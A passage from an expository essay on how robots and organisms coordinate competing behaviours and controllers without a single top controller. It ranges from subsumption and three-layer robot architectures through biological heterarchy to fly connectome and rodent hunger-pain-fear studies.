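With all three acts available, the robot would settle on wandering, whereas McCulloch's net either froze or kept switching, depending on which neurons sent the vetoes. Runaway keeps sending messages even while Avoid overrides it at Turn, so it keeps blocking Pathplan. With Pathplan blocked, Wander's headings reach Avoid, and Avoid's commands reach the wheels. (If Avoid's suppression runs out before the next heading arrives, Runaway takes over in the gaps, and the robot alternates between wandering and running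 away.) Anyone who walked up to the robot would make it abandon its trip and set off in a random direction. It would resume the trip only after they left.

### Why robot builders moved on

Brooks's robots were much faster than those that planned everything in advance, but the approach seemed to reach a limit. In *On Three-Layer Architectures*, a history of robot control up to the late 1990s, Gat describes Herbert, a robot that looked for and collected empty soda cans in an office, as the peak of the approach. There is no record of Herbert completing the whole task without a mistake, and Gat writes that no later subsumption robot had matched its abilities.

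Gat quotes a critique that Hartley and Pipitone published in 1991 after trying subsumption. Their main complaint was that the layers are not really separate, because a later layer works by interfering with the inside of an earlier one. Its designer therefore has to know how the earlier layer works, and a small change at the bottom can mean redesigning everything above it. They also found that ranking one behaviour above another was sometimes arbitrary, and that "sometimes the low level should override higher levels".

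Designers can meet this last objection by adding wires that run upwards, such as the extra wire from Runaway to Pathplan. But that wire would create a circle that is hard to spot in a large diagram. Designers would miss it if they tested each new wire only against the behaviour it was meant to stop.

Gat worked on rival designs himself, including a small robot called Tooth that collected foam cups and carried them to a light. Its higher layers gave the lower ones input or advice instead of replacing their results, and it ran dozens of trials without failing. Gat concedes that Herbert had the harder task because it had to find cans by vision. Tooth also had a serious drawback, since giving it a new task meant rewriting its program.

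Around 1990, at least three groups independently developed similar three-layer solutions to this problem. The controller runs fast feedback loops and stores almost nothing. The sequencer keeps a record of what has happened, selects which loop should run, and supplies its settings. The deliberator does slow work such as planning. In Gat's version, the sequencer controls when the planner runs, so the deliberator is not simply in charge, although it is the slowest and most sophisticated layer.

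These designs replaced much of the dominance in Brooks's robot with reference-setting. The change is smaller than Gat's account suggests, since Pathplan already gave Avoid a heading and left it to deal with the obstacles. One of the three groups also based its sequencer on subsumption. Bryson (2000), in *Cross-paradigm analysis of autonomous agent architecture*, reviewed several design traditions and concluded that the features favoured by long use in real systems include modules and a hierarchy for choosing between them. Brooks's robot has both, but its hierarchy is fixed in the wiring.

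Robots of 2025 and 2026 still have layers, but many of those layers are now neural networks. In February 2025 the American company Figure presented Helix, a control system for its humanoid robots. A large model trained on images and text interprets the scene 7 to 9 times a second, and a smaller network uses its output to control the robot's movements 200 times a second. In January 2026 Figure added a third network, which handles balance and runs 1,000 times a second. The large model guides the smaller network instead of cutting off its signals, so Helix is closer to the three-layer designs than to subsumption.

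### Can a fixed order handle many desires?

Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, accepts that a creature can do a great deal without concepts. Someone doing a jigsaw puzzle can go by the shapes in front of them, because a correctly placed piece never gets in the way of another. But someone making tea for guests has to know how many people are coming, put out enough cups, and arrange the tray so that it can be carried safely to the parlour. Most of this information isn't visible in the kitchen, so they have to remember it or work it out.

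Kirsh also doubts that a fixed order of dominance can cope with many desires. Such an order works for a simple creature whose hunger outranks its thirst until it has eaten enough. But in his example of choosing between a dismal breakfast now and a voucher for a five-course lunch, ranking hunger above thirst doesn't help, because hunger is a reason for both options, and taste, comfort and diet matter too. He concludes that a creature with many desires has to represent them and weigh them against each other.

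One reply is that subsumption never excluded this. Brooks's list includes reasoning about objects from level 5 upwards, though he had not built those levels, and he later argued that most behaviour needs no such reasoning. *Planning in Subsumption Architectures* (Chalfant, 1994) gives each behaviour a predictor that estimates the result of its action, so the robot can try out plans on imagined sensor readings without a central planner. But each predictor contains a partial model of the world, so Chalfant answers Kirsh largely by adding what Kirsh said was missing. May's experiment with marriage partners suggests that weighing desires doesn't guarantee a consistent ranking either.

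### Behaviours without fixed ranks

Pattie Maes, who also worked at MIT, removed the fixed order in *How to Do the Right Thing* (1989), which describes a network of modules that raise and lower one another's activation. Each module has a list of conditions that must hold before it can act and a list of effects its action should have. The robot's goals add activation to modules that would achieve them, and its sensors add it to modules whose conditions they detect. A module acts when all its conditions hold and its activation is high enough.

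Suppose a robot's goal is to serve a drink. Activation flows to the module that hands over a full cup. Because the cup is empty, that module passes activation back to the module that fills cups, which passes some to the module that picks up a cup. If a cup is within reach, the robot picks it up first. Modules that would undo each other's conditions inhibit each other, and the one with more activation at that moment wins.

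These links represent means and ends, unlike suppression wires. Filling the cup gets its activation from what it makes possible. The links can also form a circle, since a robot has to move to reach its charger and has to be charged to move.

With this flexibility, the robot's priorities can't be read off a diagram, because they depend on all the activations at once. Bryson's *Hierarchy and sequence vs full parallelism in action selection* argues against another kind of full parallelism, in which every behaviour is considered all the time. It compares this design with one that attends to a few behaviours at once, and concludes that the second suits complex systems better.

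### A central switch

Prescott and colleagues found much in the rat's brain that resembles subsumption. In one experiment they describe, rats learned to fear a tone that came before an electric shock. The experimenters then played the tone without the shock for several weeks, until the fear disappeared. When the experimenters damaged part of the frontal cortex, the fear came back at full strength on the first trial. The lower circuit had kept the connection between tone and shock, and the cortex had been inhibiting that circuit, much as a later layer inhibits an earlier one that is still running.

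But they think fixed wires like these are too rigid to settle every conflict in an animal with many behaviours. If every behaviour can inhibit every other, *n* behaviours need *n*(*n* − 1) connections. A central switch needs only 2*n*, one to and one from each behaviour. Ten behaviours need 90 connections without the switch and 20 with it, and an eleventh adds 20 without the switch and two with it.

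If the order of priority is fixed, subsumption needs fewer connections than either a central switch or mutual inhibition. Ten behaviours that send commands down the same line need only nine points of suppression, each letting one behaviour replace the commands of all those below it. So saving connections is a good reason to choose a central switch over mutual inhibition, but the reason to choose it over subsumption has to be that it can change its priorities.

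Prescott and colleagues propose that the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, are such a switch. They constantly inhibit the circuits that produce movement, and lift that inhibition for whichever behaviour has the strongest input signal. When experimenters blocked the inhibition of a midbrain area for turning the head, rats could still find and bite an object near their whiskers, but they could not help turning towards every touch. The circuits that carry out a movement therefore seem to be separate from those that control whether it happens.

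A switch like this has no goal of its own and doesn't set any behaviour's reference, but it needs bids it can compare, which Prescott and colleagues call a "common currency". If each bid depends only on the behaviour that makes it, the bids form a scale of value, and the robot or animal's choices can't be circular. Circular choices are possible only if a bid also depends on the other options available.

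### McCulloch's last robot

McCulloch later worked on the same problem. He thought all vertebrates have about 25 mutually exclusive modes of behaviour, such as sleeping, fighting and fleeing. He also thought the reticular formation, a network of neurons in the core of the brainstem, selects among them. In 1969 he, William Kilmer and Jay Blum published a computer model of how it might do this. They hoped the model would one day control a robot. In *Is there an integrative center in the vertebrate brain-stem?*, Humphries, Gurney and Prescott (2005) were the first to try this.

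The version they used has twelve modules, none of which controls the others. Each module receives an estimate of how suitable each mode is, combines it with the estimates of two other modules, and passes on the result. The model selects a mode when at least ten of the twelve modules rate it above 0.51 and at least ten rate each of the others below 0.49. Given random inputs, it failed to select a mode within 30 steps in 1,501 of 10,000 runs, although Kilmer had claimed in 1997 that it would always select one.

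The robot moved on a grey floor with two black tiles and two white ones. It could fill an energy store on a black tile and turn the stored energy into usable energy on a white tile. It had to choose between wandering, avoiding obstacles and the two kinds of reloading, and without reloading it ran out of energy in 500 seconds. In simulation, a simple program that always chose the action with the strongest bid kept the robot running for 18,972 seconds on average. The original model kept it running for little longer than 500 seconds, about as long as a program that chose at random.

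The original model rewires itself at random before every decision. When Humphries and colleagues fixed the connections, one of five random wirings lasted 2,937 seconds on average. They then improved the wirings by repeatedly keeping the most successful ones, mixing them and making small random changes. The best of these lasted 105,023 seconds on average, or about 29 hours, and its longest run was more than 85 hours. They tested it once on a real robot, where it lasted over 6,000 seconds.

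The comparison favoured the model, because Humphries and colleagues had bred its wiring for the task but had not tuned the formulas for the bids in the same way. They don't claim that the model is generally better than choosing the strongest bid. With noisier inputs, the best wiring lasted only 3,023 seconds. They suggest that the model should cope well with damage, because no single module stands for any one behaviour. But with twelve modules and McCulloch's 25 modes, it would need 900 links, compared with 600 for mutual inhibition and 50 for a central switch.

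The successful wirings also reintroduced a kind of ranking. In the best ones, the bid for reloading on white tiles reached the most modules, followed by reloading on black tiles, avoiding obstacles and wandering. None of the twelve modules controlled the others, but the connections between them and the sensors gave some behaviours more influence over the choice.

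## How do organisms coordinate many controllers with none on top?

Coordinating control with nothing in overall charge is harder for organisms than for the robot that ran on McCulloch's brainstem model, because organisms regulate a huge number of processes at once, many of which involve no nerves. The philosophers of biology William Bechtel and Leonardo Bich argue that organisms manage this with many controllers, none of them at the top.

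### Production and control

Bechtel and Bich divide an organism's mechanisms into two kinds, production and control. Production mechanisms do the basic work, such as building proteins, breaking down sugar and moving the body. Control mechanisms measure some condition inside or outside the organism and adjust other mechanisms accordingly.

Organisms coordinate their controllers by changing constraints, which are structures that channel energy into useful work. For example, the cylinder of a steam engine makes the steam push a piston instead of escaping in all directions. Some constraints are fixed, like a pipe or a bone. Control mechanisms change the flexible ones, like a valve or a joint. A steam engine's governor senses the engine's speed and lets in more or less steam. It uses very little energy and does none of the engine's work.

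Control in this sense covers more than control loops. Bich and Bechtel (2022) write in *Control Mechanisms* that control mechanisms control other mechanisms, not variables, so a control mechanism doesn't need a reference. When they say that A controls B, A may dominate B by switching it off, set B's reference, or just make B work faster.

Bechtel (2022), in *Levels in Biological Organisms*, argues that production mechanisms form a hierarchy but control mechanisms often don't. In the production hierarchy, each mechanism is made of smaller parts. A muscle consists of cells, and the cells contain myosin, a protein that pulls on another protein to make the cell contract. This relation can't run in a circle, because a muscle can't be a part of its own myosin. But a control mechanism and the mechanism it controls aren't parts of each other, so the same reasoning doesn't rule out circles of control.

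### What a pyramid requires

In a pyramid of control, such as an army's chain of command, everyone has one immediate superior, each level has fewer controllers than the level below, and commands only run downwards. A single controller at the top settles any conflict. According to their 2026 chapter *Autonomy and Heterarchy*, Bich and Bechtel think that control in organisms commonly breaks several principles of hierarchy, and their other papers describe how:

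- One mechanism can have several controllers, so there may be more controllers than things to control.
- Even in places that look like the top, such as the cell nucleus or the brain, several controllers work fairly independently.
- Two controllers can each change a part of the other, so there is no single order of levels.
- When controllers send conflicting signals, the outcome depends on how the mechanism that receives them responds. Bechtel (2024), in *Hierarchy or Heterarchy of Mammalian Circadian Timekeepers?*, compares this to a university department whose chair gets incompatible instructions from two administrators and has to work out what to do.

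Controllers also need some way to work together, and Bich and Bechtel describe four in *Organization needs organization*. A mechanism can combine the signals it receives from several controllers, or a controller can have several sensors. One controller can also act on many mechanisms. For instance, some photosynthetic bacteria have a daily clock that makes photosynthesis and nitrogen fixation happen at different times, because the oxygen from photosynthesis harms the enzymes that fix nitrogen. Finally, chemicals such as serotonin can spread widely through the brain and affect each region differently, depending on its receptors.

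They give two reasons to expect this arrangement. First, a controller at the top would need all the relevant information and a suitable command for every situation, which is hard even for a human manager. Second, evolution adds controllers one at a time, and a new one can last if it helps the organism or at least doesn't disrupt it, whether or not it fits into a pyramid. But adding controllers one at a time doesn't guarantee a heterarchy. Brooks added his robot's layers that way, and the order in which they override each other contains no circle, so we need to look at real organisms.

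### Two sugars and one set of genes

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* can digest lactose, but glucose is a better source of energy. The bacterium would waste energy making the enzymes that digest lactose when there is no lactose or plenty of glucose. Two proteins control the genes for these enzymes.

The lac repressor binds to the DNA and blocks the genes. When lactose is present, the cell turns some of it into a similar sugar, allolactose, which binds to the repressor and makes it release the DNA. The other protein, CAP, helps switch the genes on, but only after binding to a molecule that the cell makes when glucose is absent. The genes are fully active only when the repressor is off the DNA and CAP is on it.

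Neither protein controls the other, and no third controller compares glucose with lactose. Both proteins bind to the DNA, which combines the two signals. This is about the smallest possible heterarchy in Bechtel and Bich's sense.

*E. coli* steers with a separate system. It has five to ten flagella, long filaments that rotate. When they all turn anticlockwise, they push the cell forward. When some turn clockwise, the cell tumbles and then sets off in a new direction. Five types of receptor, each sensitive to different chemicals, jointly affect how often the cell tumbles. If nutrients are increasing or toxins are decreasing, it swims for longer before tumbling.

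To detect an increase, the cell needs a baseline to compare the present concentration with. One enzyme constantly adds small chemical tags to the receptors, which makes them more responsive. Another enzyme, which the receptors' output activates, removes the tags. The number of tags therefore follows the recent concentration, and the receptors respond to changes from it. Bich and Bechtel cite a finding that a given percentage change produces the same response across a 100,000-fold range of concentrations. The system keeps updating its baseline, so no higher controller has to set it.

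Biologists have found no central controller above these two systems, although they also know little about how *E. coli* coordinates its controllers.

### Blood glucose in mammals

The control of blood glucose, the example in the 2026 chapter, involves more of the body than the single feedback loop in the pancreas that textbooks often describe. The table combines the descriptions in Bechtel and Bich (2024), in *Organisms Need Mechanisms; Mechanisms Need Organisms*, and in Bechtel's paper on clocks.

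| Controller | What it measures | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| β cells in the pancreas | High blood glucose | They release insulin, which makes muscle and fat take up glucose and the liver store it as glycogen |
| α cells in the pancreas | Low blood glucose | They release glucagon, which makes the liver break down glycogen and make new glucose |
| Arcuate nucleus, in the hypothalamus at the base of the brain | Ghrelin (a sign of an empty stomach), leptin (a sign of body fat) and insulin | It starts or stops feeding |
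| Orexin neurons, also in the hypothalamus | Signals from the arcuate nucleus and many other places | They promote eating and wakefulness |
| Suprachiasmatic nucleus, also in the hypothalamus | Light, and signals related to food | It affects the daily timing of feeding, hormones and the liver's activity |

After a meal, blood glucose rises, the β cells release more insulin, and the body stores the excess. Between meals, the α cells release more glucagon, and the liver returns glucose to the blood. But the liver's glycogen eventually runs out, and then the animal has to eat.

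The arcuate nucleus contains one group of neurons that promotes eating and another that ends it. Ghrelin excites the first group, while leptin and insulin inhibit it and excite the second. The first group also inhibits the second, so whether the animal eats depends on the balance of these signals. If the balance favours eating, the arcuate nucleus activates the orexin neurons. These also help to keep the animal awake, and silencing them is enough to cause deep sleep. Hunger therefore affects alertness as well as appetite, which is useful for an animal that has to find food.

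Bich, Mossio and Soto (2020), in *Glycemia Regulation*, point out that a designer builds a thermostat's setting into one of its parts, but that nobody has clearly identified a part that holds the body's reference level for glucose, and there may not be one.

A control loop can work without a stored reference. Let *G* be the level of glucose in the blood. Suppose that glucose enters the blood at a rate of 10 − *G*, because the α cells release less glucagon as *G* rises, and leaves at a rate of *G*, because the β cells release more insulin. The two rates are equal when *G* is 5, and glucose returns to 5 after any brief disturbance. If the muscles become less sensitive to insulin and glucose leaves at a rate of only *G*/2, it settles at about 6.7 instead. The system behaves as if its reference had changed from 5 to 6.7, but neither number is stored anywhere in the pancreas. Both result from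 the whole system, including the muscles.

The pancreas is also an example of several controllers that don't form a circle. Insulin from the β cells inhibits the α cells directly, but in this account the α cells affect the β cells only by raising blood glucose. Opening a window in a heated room similarly changes the temperature the thermostat measures but not its setting.

### Is there a master clock?

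Of the controllers in the table, the suprachiasmatic nucleus (SCN) looks most like a top-level controller. It follows the cycle of light and dark, and biologists long regarded it as the master clock behind the body's daily rhythms. In 1990 Ralph and colleagues removed the SCN from normal hamsters and implanted one from mutant hamsters with an unusually short daily rhythm. The recipients then had the short rhythm too.

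Researchers later found clocks in nearly every kind of cell, many of which respond to cues other than light. If mice, which are active at night, can eat only during the day, the clock in the liver shifts to match their meals, while the SCN stays in step with the light. Bechtel also describes how the pancreas can adjust the liver's clock through insulin and glucagon. When experimenters disabled the clock in the liver alone, gene activity in fat and lung tissue no longer adjusted to daytime meals.

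The SCN therefore doesn't have sole control over the other clocks. Henrik Oster and his colleagues accept this, but still put the SCN above the rest because it keeps the body's rhythms going when other cues are missing or conflicting. Bechtel denies that the SCN is on top, because signals about food reach it too. It has receptors for ghrelin and leptin, and fasting reduces its electrical activity. A dose of ghrelin at the start of a mouse's active period delayed the mouse's daily rhythm.

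This evidence is weaker because a drop in electrical activity isn't the same as a change in timing, and a single dose of a hormone shows only that food signals can move the clock, not that ordinary meals do. The experiments with daytime feeding suggest that meals usually don't move it much. Bechtel says it is still unclear how the SCN responds to these signals.

The SCN and the arcuate nucleus might control each other in a circle. In mice, signals from the SCN make the neurons that end eating more responsive to leptin towards the end of the night. Nerve fibres also run back from the arcuate nucleus to the SCN, but their effect on the SCN's timekeeping is uncertain.

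### Body temperature and water

The case for two loops that change each other's references is stronger in the control of body temperature and water. The further the body's core temperature rises above normal, the more the hypothalamus increases sweating and blood flow to the skin, as *Hydration Considerations to Improve the Physical Performance and Health of Firefighters* (2024) describes. The water loop senses how concentrated the blood is. If it is too concentrated, the person becomes thirsty and the brain releases vasopressin, a hormone that makes the kidneys retain water.

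Each loop's response is roughly *k*(*x* − *x*₀), where *x* is the quantity the loop senses, *x*₀ is the threshold above which it responds, and *k* is its sensitivity, or how strongly it responds above that threshold. The threshold acts as the loop's reference, so one loop sets the other's reference only if it changes the other's *x*₀.

As with the open window, much of heat's effect on thirst comes from a change in *x*, the quantity that the water loop senses, rather than in *x*₀. *Core-Perception Coupling* (2026) explains that sweat is more dilute than blood, so sweating leaves the blood more concentrated, which makes people thirsty. But in the 1990s, Takamata and colleagues investigated more direct effects in people. Concentrated blood appeared to delay sweating, and body heat appeared to change how strongly blood concentration drives thirst and vasopressin release.

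The evidence that blood concentration affects cooling is fairly good. *Osmoreceptors do not exhibit a sex-dependent modulation of forearm skin blood flow and sweating* (2014) describes an experiment in which researchers gave men and women either concentrated or normal saline through a drip, and heated them until their core temperature had risen by 1.5°C. This took the men an average of 60 minutes with normal saline and 55 with concentrated saline, and the women 56 and 51. People with more concentrated blood warmed up about 9% faster, presumably because they were losing less heat. The heating times alone can't show whether they started to sweat at a higher temperature (a change in *x*₀) or sweated less once they had started (a change in *k*).

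The effect of heat on the water loop is less certain. According to *Neurochemical Aspects of the Role of Thirst in Body Fluid Homeostasis* (2025), early experiments on dogs found that warming a small region at the front of the hypothalamus raised the blood concentration at which they became thirsty. Fever and a drug that raises body temperature had a similar effect. This would be a change in *x*₀ itself. But warming one part of the brain differs from being out in the sun, and fever brings immune signals that may suppress thirst by themselves. The review also suggests that the brain may detect heat and blood concentration through the same channels. If both excite those channels, warmth should make thirst start at a lower blood concentration, which is the opposite of what happened in the dogs.

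Such a shift is also hard to measure in people. Physiologists give blood concentration in milliosmoles per kilogram, a measure of dissolved particles. *The sensitivity of the human thirst response to changes in plasma osmolality*, a systematic review, lists studies in which healthy young adults became thirsty at average concentrations of 261, 281 and 287.5. *Water Intake, Water Balance, and the Elusive Daily Water Requirement* lists vasopressin thresholds between 282 and 288 in small groups of men. Such differences could easily hide a shift of a few units, so experimenters need to test the same people both warm and cool.

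They also have to keep track of blood volume. When blood volume falls, vasopressin responds more strongly to a given rise in concentration, according to *The Role of Water Homeostasis in Muscle Function and Frailty* (2019). Sweating reduces blood volume, so someone who has been in the heat may have a stronger vasopressin response even if their temperature has no direct effect on the water loop. This would also change *k*, not the reference.

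If both direct effects are real changes in threshold, the two loops form a mutually adjusting group. A dehydrated person would tolerate a higher temperature before sweating, and a hot person would tolerate more concentrated blood before drinking. The body could then balance temperature control against water conservation without a third controller to rank the two.

### Many tops or no top

Bechtel and Bich borrow the word "heterarchy" from McCulloch and extend it from preferences to control, so that mechanism A might control B, B control C, and C control A. They are right that an organism could work this way, but most of their clearest examples contain no such loop.

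If a hierarchy is any control structure without a circle, the two proteins that control the lactose genes form a hierarchy with two tops. An organism with fifty independent controllers would have no single chief, but it would have fifty tops. McCulloch's six-neuron animal has no top, because each of its three acts gives way to another.

Circles are also easy to find if any feedback counts as control. Even a thermostat and its furnace affect each other, but nobody would call them a heterarchy. Bich and Bechtel use a stricter test for a cycle: each controller must act on a part of the other. They cite the nervous and immune systems, which influence each other. The controllers of temperature and water may be another case. There is strong evidence that organisms have many controllers with no common superior, but much less that these controllers set each other's references in circles.

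### Is survival the top end?

All these controllers could still serve one goal. Principia Cybernetica Web ranks the goal of survival above those of drinking and lifting a glass, and Bechtel and Bich themselves seem to agree. Bich and colleagues write that keeping glucose stable is a means to staying alive, and Bechtel and Bich call self-maintenance the "ultimate norm" of living systems.

The idea comes from a theory of biological function that *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* (Mossio, Saborido and Moreno, 2009) sets out. In this theory, a part's function is what it contributes to maintaining the organism that, in turn, maintains the part. The heart keeps the rest of the body alive by pumping blood, and the rest of the body keeps the heart alive. This explains why pumping is a function of the heart and making a thumping sound is not. It also gives a standard by which a heart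 can fail.

But self-maintenance describes what the whole organism does, and no part receives it as a signal. A β cell responds to glucose but can't sense whether the animal will survive. Bechtel and Bich similarly argue that an enzyme's norm is part of how the enzyme is built, and that the enzyme doesn't represent it.

Biologists often add IPTG to *E. coli* cultures. It binds to the lac repressor just as allolactose does, but the cell can't digest it. The bacteria still make the enzymes for digesting lactose, which wastes energy and doesn't help them survive. A thirsty person on a drip can stop drinking because they no longer need the water, but the repressor can't make a similar adjustment because it responds only to the molecule that binds to it.

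Survival is therefore not at the top of the reference-setting relation. It might still be at the top of the means–end relation, depending on what it means to pursue one thing because it brings about another. β cells exist because they helped earlier animals stay alive, but survival plays no part in what makes a β cell release insulin now.

Reproduction competes with survival even as an explanation of why an organism's parts exist. Pacific salmon die after they spawn, and most of Sachs and Marsan's hungry rats mated before they ate. If natural selection determines what the parts are for, survival looks like a means to reproduction. Mossio and his colleagues avoid this problem by basing functions on how the organism maintains itself now. But on their account, the heart and the lungs help to maintain each other, so the means–end relation between the parts is circular, and "survival" refers to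 the continuation of that circle rather than to another step in it.

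## Do nervous systems show a top controller or a common scale of value?

If an animal has a chief controller, the brain is the obvious place to look for it. Until recently, nobody could follow the wiring of a complex animal from its senses through its brain to its muscles and glands. Biologists had mapped the fruit fly's brain and its nerve cord, the fly's version of a spinal cord, but in different flies. Bates, Phelps and colleagues (2026) mapped both in a single female fly for *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*. They cut her nervous system into 7,010 slices, photographed them with an electron microscope, and used software to trace about 160,000 neurons from slice to slice. Correcting the software's mistakes took 155 people three and a half years.

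### Measuring influence in a fly

The map contains about 24 billion pairs of neurons, and Bates and colleagues calculated an influence score for each pair. They feed a steady signal into one neuron and let it spread until activity stops changing. Each neuron's activity is a weighted sum of the activity of the neurons that connect to it, with each connection weighted by its share of the receiving neuron's input synapses. Suppose 30% of neuron B's input synapses come from neuron A, and 20% of neuron C's come from B. If there are no other routes, a signal of 1 in A produces 0.3 in B and 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 in C. The score is the logarithm of this activity plus a constant that keeps it from going below zero, so it drops by roughly the same amount with each extra step between two neurons.

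The score has no sign, because the calculation treats inhibitory connections the same as excitatory ones. If A excites C by one route and inhibits it equally by another, the two effects might cancel in a living fly, but the score adds them. A high score means that A is well placed to affect C, but doesn't indicate whether A would start or stop C's activity. The scores are calculated entirely from wiring, without recordings of activity, and Bates and colleagues call them "no substitute for experiments". They also identified the neurons on both sides of only 18% of the synapses, although the synapse counts between matching types of neuron agreed well with earlier maps.

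They found that most groups of motor neurons get their strongest influence from sensors in the same body part. Sensors in the pharynx, for example, have the most influence on the neurons that move the pharynx. Those movements change what the sensors detect, which closes a loop through the body, much like one of McCulloch's dromes. More distant sensors have a weaker influence. Those in the crop, where the fly stores food, might stop it from swallowing when the crop fills too quickly.

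Longer connections link these local loops. About 1,300 of the fly's neurons run down from the brain to the nerve cord, and about 1,800 run up. The descending neurons outnumber the 1,031 neurons that control the fly's muscles, glands and internal organs. So many would be unexpected in the traditional picture, where the brain decides what to do and sends a few commands down to circuits that carry them out. A central controller is still possible, but it would have to send very detailed commands.

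Some of the long connections act on the senses. For example, a touch on the head should excite a neuron that reduces touch signals from the rest of the body. Bates and colleagues note that changing a sensor's signal can shift a loop's effective setpoint. If a loop receives *ks* instead of *s* and drives it to the reference *r*, then *s* settles at *r*/*k*, so halving *k* doubles the level the loop maintains. One circuit could therefore change another's effective setpoint without sending it a target.

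### Modules and supervisors

Bates and colleagues sorted the ascending and descending neurons into 17 groups by the similarity of their connections and linked 13 of the groups to behaviours such as walking, feeding, grooming and escaping from threats. They inferred most of these roles, because biologists already knew the function of only about 9% of the neurons.

The groups for walking and for responding to threats both strongly influence the group that controls posture. Bates and colleagues compare this arrangement to Brooks's subsumption architecture, in which one behaviour can override or use another. They also traced a circuit that looks like dominance, in which a neuron that responds to threats could stiffen all six legs and, through a second neuron, inhibit a third that promotes walking. For this circuit, the map includes the sign of each connection (excitatory or inhibitory), because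 software predicted which chemical each neuron releases.

But flight steering and head orienting strongly influence each other, so influence in the fly is not a strict hierarchy. Nor is this a circle of McCulloch's kind, because a fly can turn its head and body at once. Neither activity has to prevent the other, and the two groups may excite each other. If each changes the direction that the other aims for, they form a mutually adjusting group, but only an experiment could show that. The diagram that suggests a hierarchy shows only the strongest 15% of influences between groups. Including weaker ones could add circles but not remove any.

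The best candidates for a top controller are the mushroom body, where flies learn about smells, and the central complex, which handles navigation. The networks that contain them have little influence on muscles and glands, and Bates and colleagues suggest these networks supervise other circuits. For example, one neuron from the mushroom body probably learns to respond to smells the fly associates with safety, and it is well placed to inhibit a neuron that makes the fly back away.

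The central complex contains something very like a reference. It compares the fly's heading with its goal direction, and the map suggests that the difference drives the neurons that steer its flight. Signals from the steering neurons also travel back up, but they seem to update the fly's estimate of its heading, which is what the loop senses, rather than its goal.

Each supervisor strongly influences only a small number of ascending and descending neurons. The mushroom body mainly affects walking and steering. Damage to these regions has limited, specific effects, which would be surprising if one of them controlled everything. The fly seems to have several partial supervisors and many circuits that can work without them, which fits Bechtel and Bich's definition of a heterarchy.

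### Which part does a dirty fly clean first?

Experimenters have to create a conflict between behaviours to find out which one takes priority. In *A suppression hierarchy among competing motor programs drives sequential grooming in Drosophila*, Seeds, Ravbar and colleagues (2014) did this by covering flies in dust, because a fly can't clean its whole body at once. The flies cleaned their eyes first, then their antennae, abdomen, wings and thorax.

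The order of cleaning movements alone doesn't show that one movement suppresses another, since each might trigger the next. Seeds and colleagues therefore bred flies in which warmth switched on the neurons for one cleaning movement. In clean flies, switching a movement on and then off did not trigger the next one. Dusted flies whose abdomen-cleaning neurons were active still cleaned their heads first. They then moved to the abdomen and stayed there, leaving the wings and thorax dirty. When the researchers cooled these flies to turn the neurons off, the flies moved on to their wings.

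Flies with active head-cleaning neurons never properly cleaned the rest of their bodies. But flies still cleaned their heads when the researchers activated all the movements for cleaning the rear of the body together. The cleaning movements therefore had an order of dominance, and those at the bottom did not override those at the top.

Two circuits could produce this order. In one, the cleaning movements differ in how sensitive they are to dust, and the fly performs the most active one. Suppose each movement's activity is the amount of dust on its body part multiplied by its sensitivity, which is 5 for the eyes and 4 for the antennae. When both are fully dusty, the fly cleans its eyes first. Once it has removed more than a fifth of the dust from them, the activity for the eyes drops below 4 and the fly switches to its antennae. In the other circuit, each movement directly inhibits all those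 below it, as in McCulloch's diagram of nested dromes. Seeds and colleagues simulated both circuits, and both reproduced the sequence. Only the first compares numbers on a common scale, so a consistent order of priorities is not evidence that an animal computes values.

Dusty flies also keep switching between wiping a body part and rubbing their legs together. Wiping dirties the legs and rubbing cleans them, so conditions keep changing and each activity appears to beat the other in turn. The simulation produced the same switching with leg rubbing near the top of an ordinary hierarchy.

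### Hunger, pain and fear

The outcome of other conflicts depends on the animal's state. Bodas, Demirci and colleagues (2026), in *A state-dependent neural circuit resolves approach-avoidance conflict*, put male flies in a chamber where they had to cross an electrified zone to reach food. About 70% of flies starved for a day crossed within five minutes, but few well-fed flies did. Hungry flies still avoided the shock when there was no smell of food, so hunger had not simply made them less sensitive to it.

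Bodas and colleagues traced this to a chain of neurons. Neurons that signal hunger make a second group respond more strongly to the smell of food, and this second group suppresses a few neurons that the fly needs in order to avoid shocks. Silencing those few neurons made even well-fed flies more willing to cross. The hunger signal has little effect on the second group without the smell. The drive to avoid a shock therefore depends on what else is available. Circular choices need this kind of dependence, but it isn't enough to produce them, and this experiment could not have found any because it had only two competing behaviours.

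In mice, hunger can suppress the response to some kinds of pain but not others. AgRP neurons in the hypothalamus, which are active when a mouse is hungry, send signals to the parabrachial nucleus, a relay for pain in the brainstem. Activity in this pathway blocks the behavioural response to inflammatory pain as effectively as hunger or painkillers do. *The analgesic effect of refeeding on acute and chronic inflammatory pain* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2019) used formalin, an irritant that causes immediate sharp pain and then a second phase of pain as the tissue becomes inflamed. A day without food reduced the response only in the second phase.

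Hunger overriding pain can't fully explain why the mice felt less pain, though it would make sense for a starving mouse to ignore a sore paw while it looks for food and still react to a fresh injury. Lee and colleagues also found that pain stayed low after the mice had eaten again, and that a meal of calorie-free agar reduced it too.

Pain can also override hunger. In *A distinct parabrachial–to–lateral hypothalamus circuit for motivational suppression of feeding by nociception* (2021), Phua, Tan and colleagues activated neurons that carry pain signals from the parabrachial nucleus to the hypothalamus in mice. The mice ate less often and were less willing to work for food. Feeding and the response to pain therefore inhibit each other, partly through the same small region, the parabrachial nucleus. Penn Today's *Select neurons brainstem may hold key treating chronic pain* describes recordings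 of parabrachial neurons that keep firing during lasting pain and also respond to information about hunger, thirst and fear.

Fear works in a similar way. In *Hypothalamic POMC Neurons Gate the Fear-Feeding Trade-Off* (Miralpeix, Eraso-Pichot and colleagues, 2026), activating another group of hypothalamic neurons made hungry mice eat less in the presence of a threat they had learned to recognise. *Toggling between food-seeking and self-preservation behaviors via hypothalamic response networks* (2023) reports that a greater need for calories makes mice seek food despite a threat, and suggests that the systems for food-seeking and self-preservation oscillate. As with wiping and leg rubbing, this alternation could happen because eating reduces hunger and hiding doesn't.

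Dominance in these mice depends on their state, but nothing suggests that it is circular. Two activities alone can't form a circle. If we count sharp and inflammatory pain separately, sharp pain overrides feeding and feeding overrides inflammatory pain, but a circle would also require inflammatory pain to override sharp pain, so that a mouse would keep licking a sore paw while something bit it.

### A common scale in the orbitofrontal cortex

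An animal whose priorities change with its state may still compare all its options on one scale at any given moment. The best evidence for such a scale comes from the orbitofrontal cortex, a brain region just above the eyes. Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad found neurons there whose activity follows the value a monkey places on an option. *Neuronal representations of value* explains that these neurons respond the same way regardless of how the option is presented or what movement the monkey has to make to get it.

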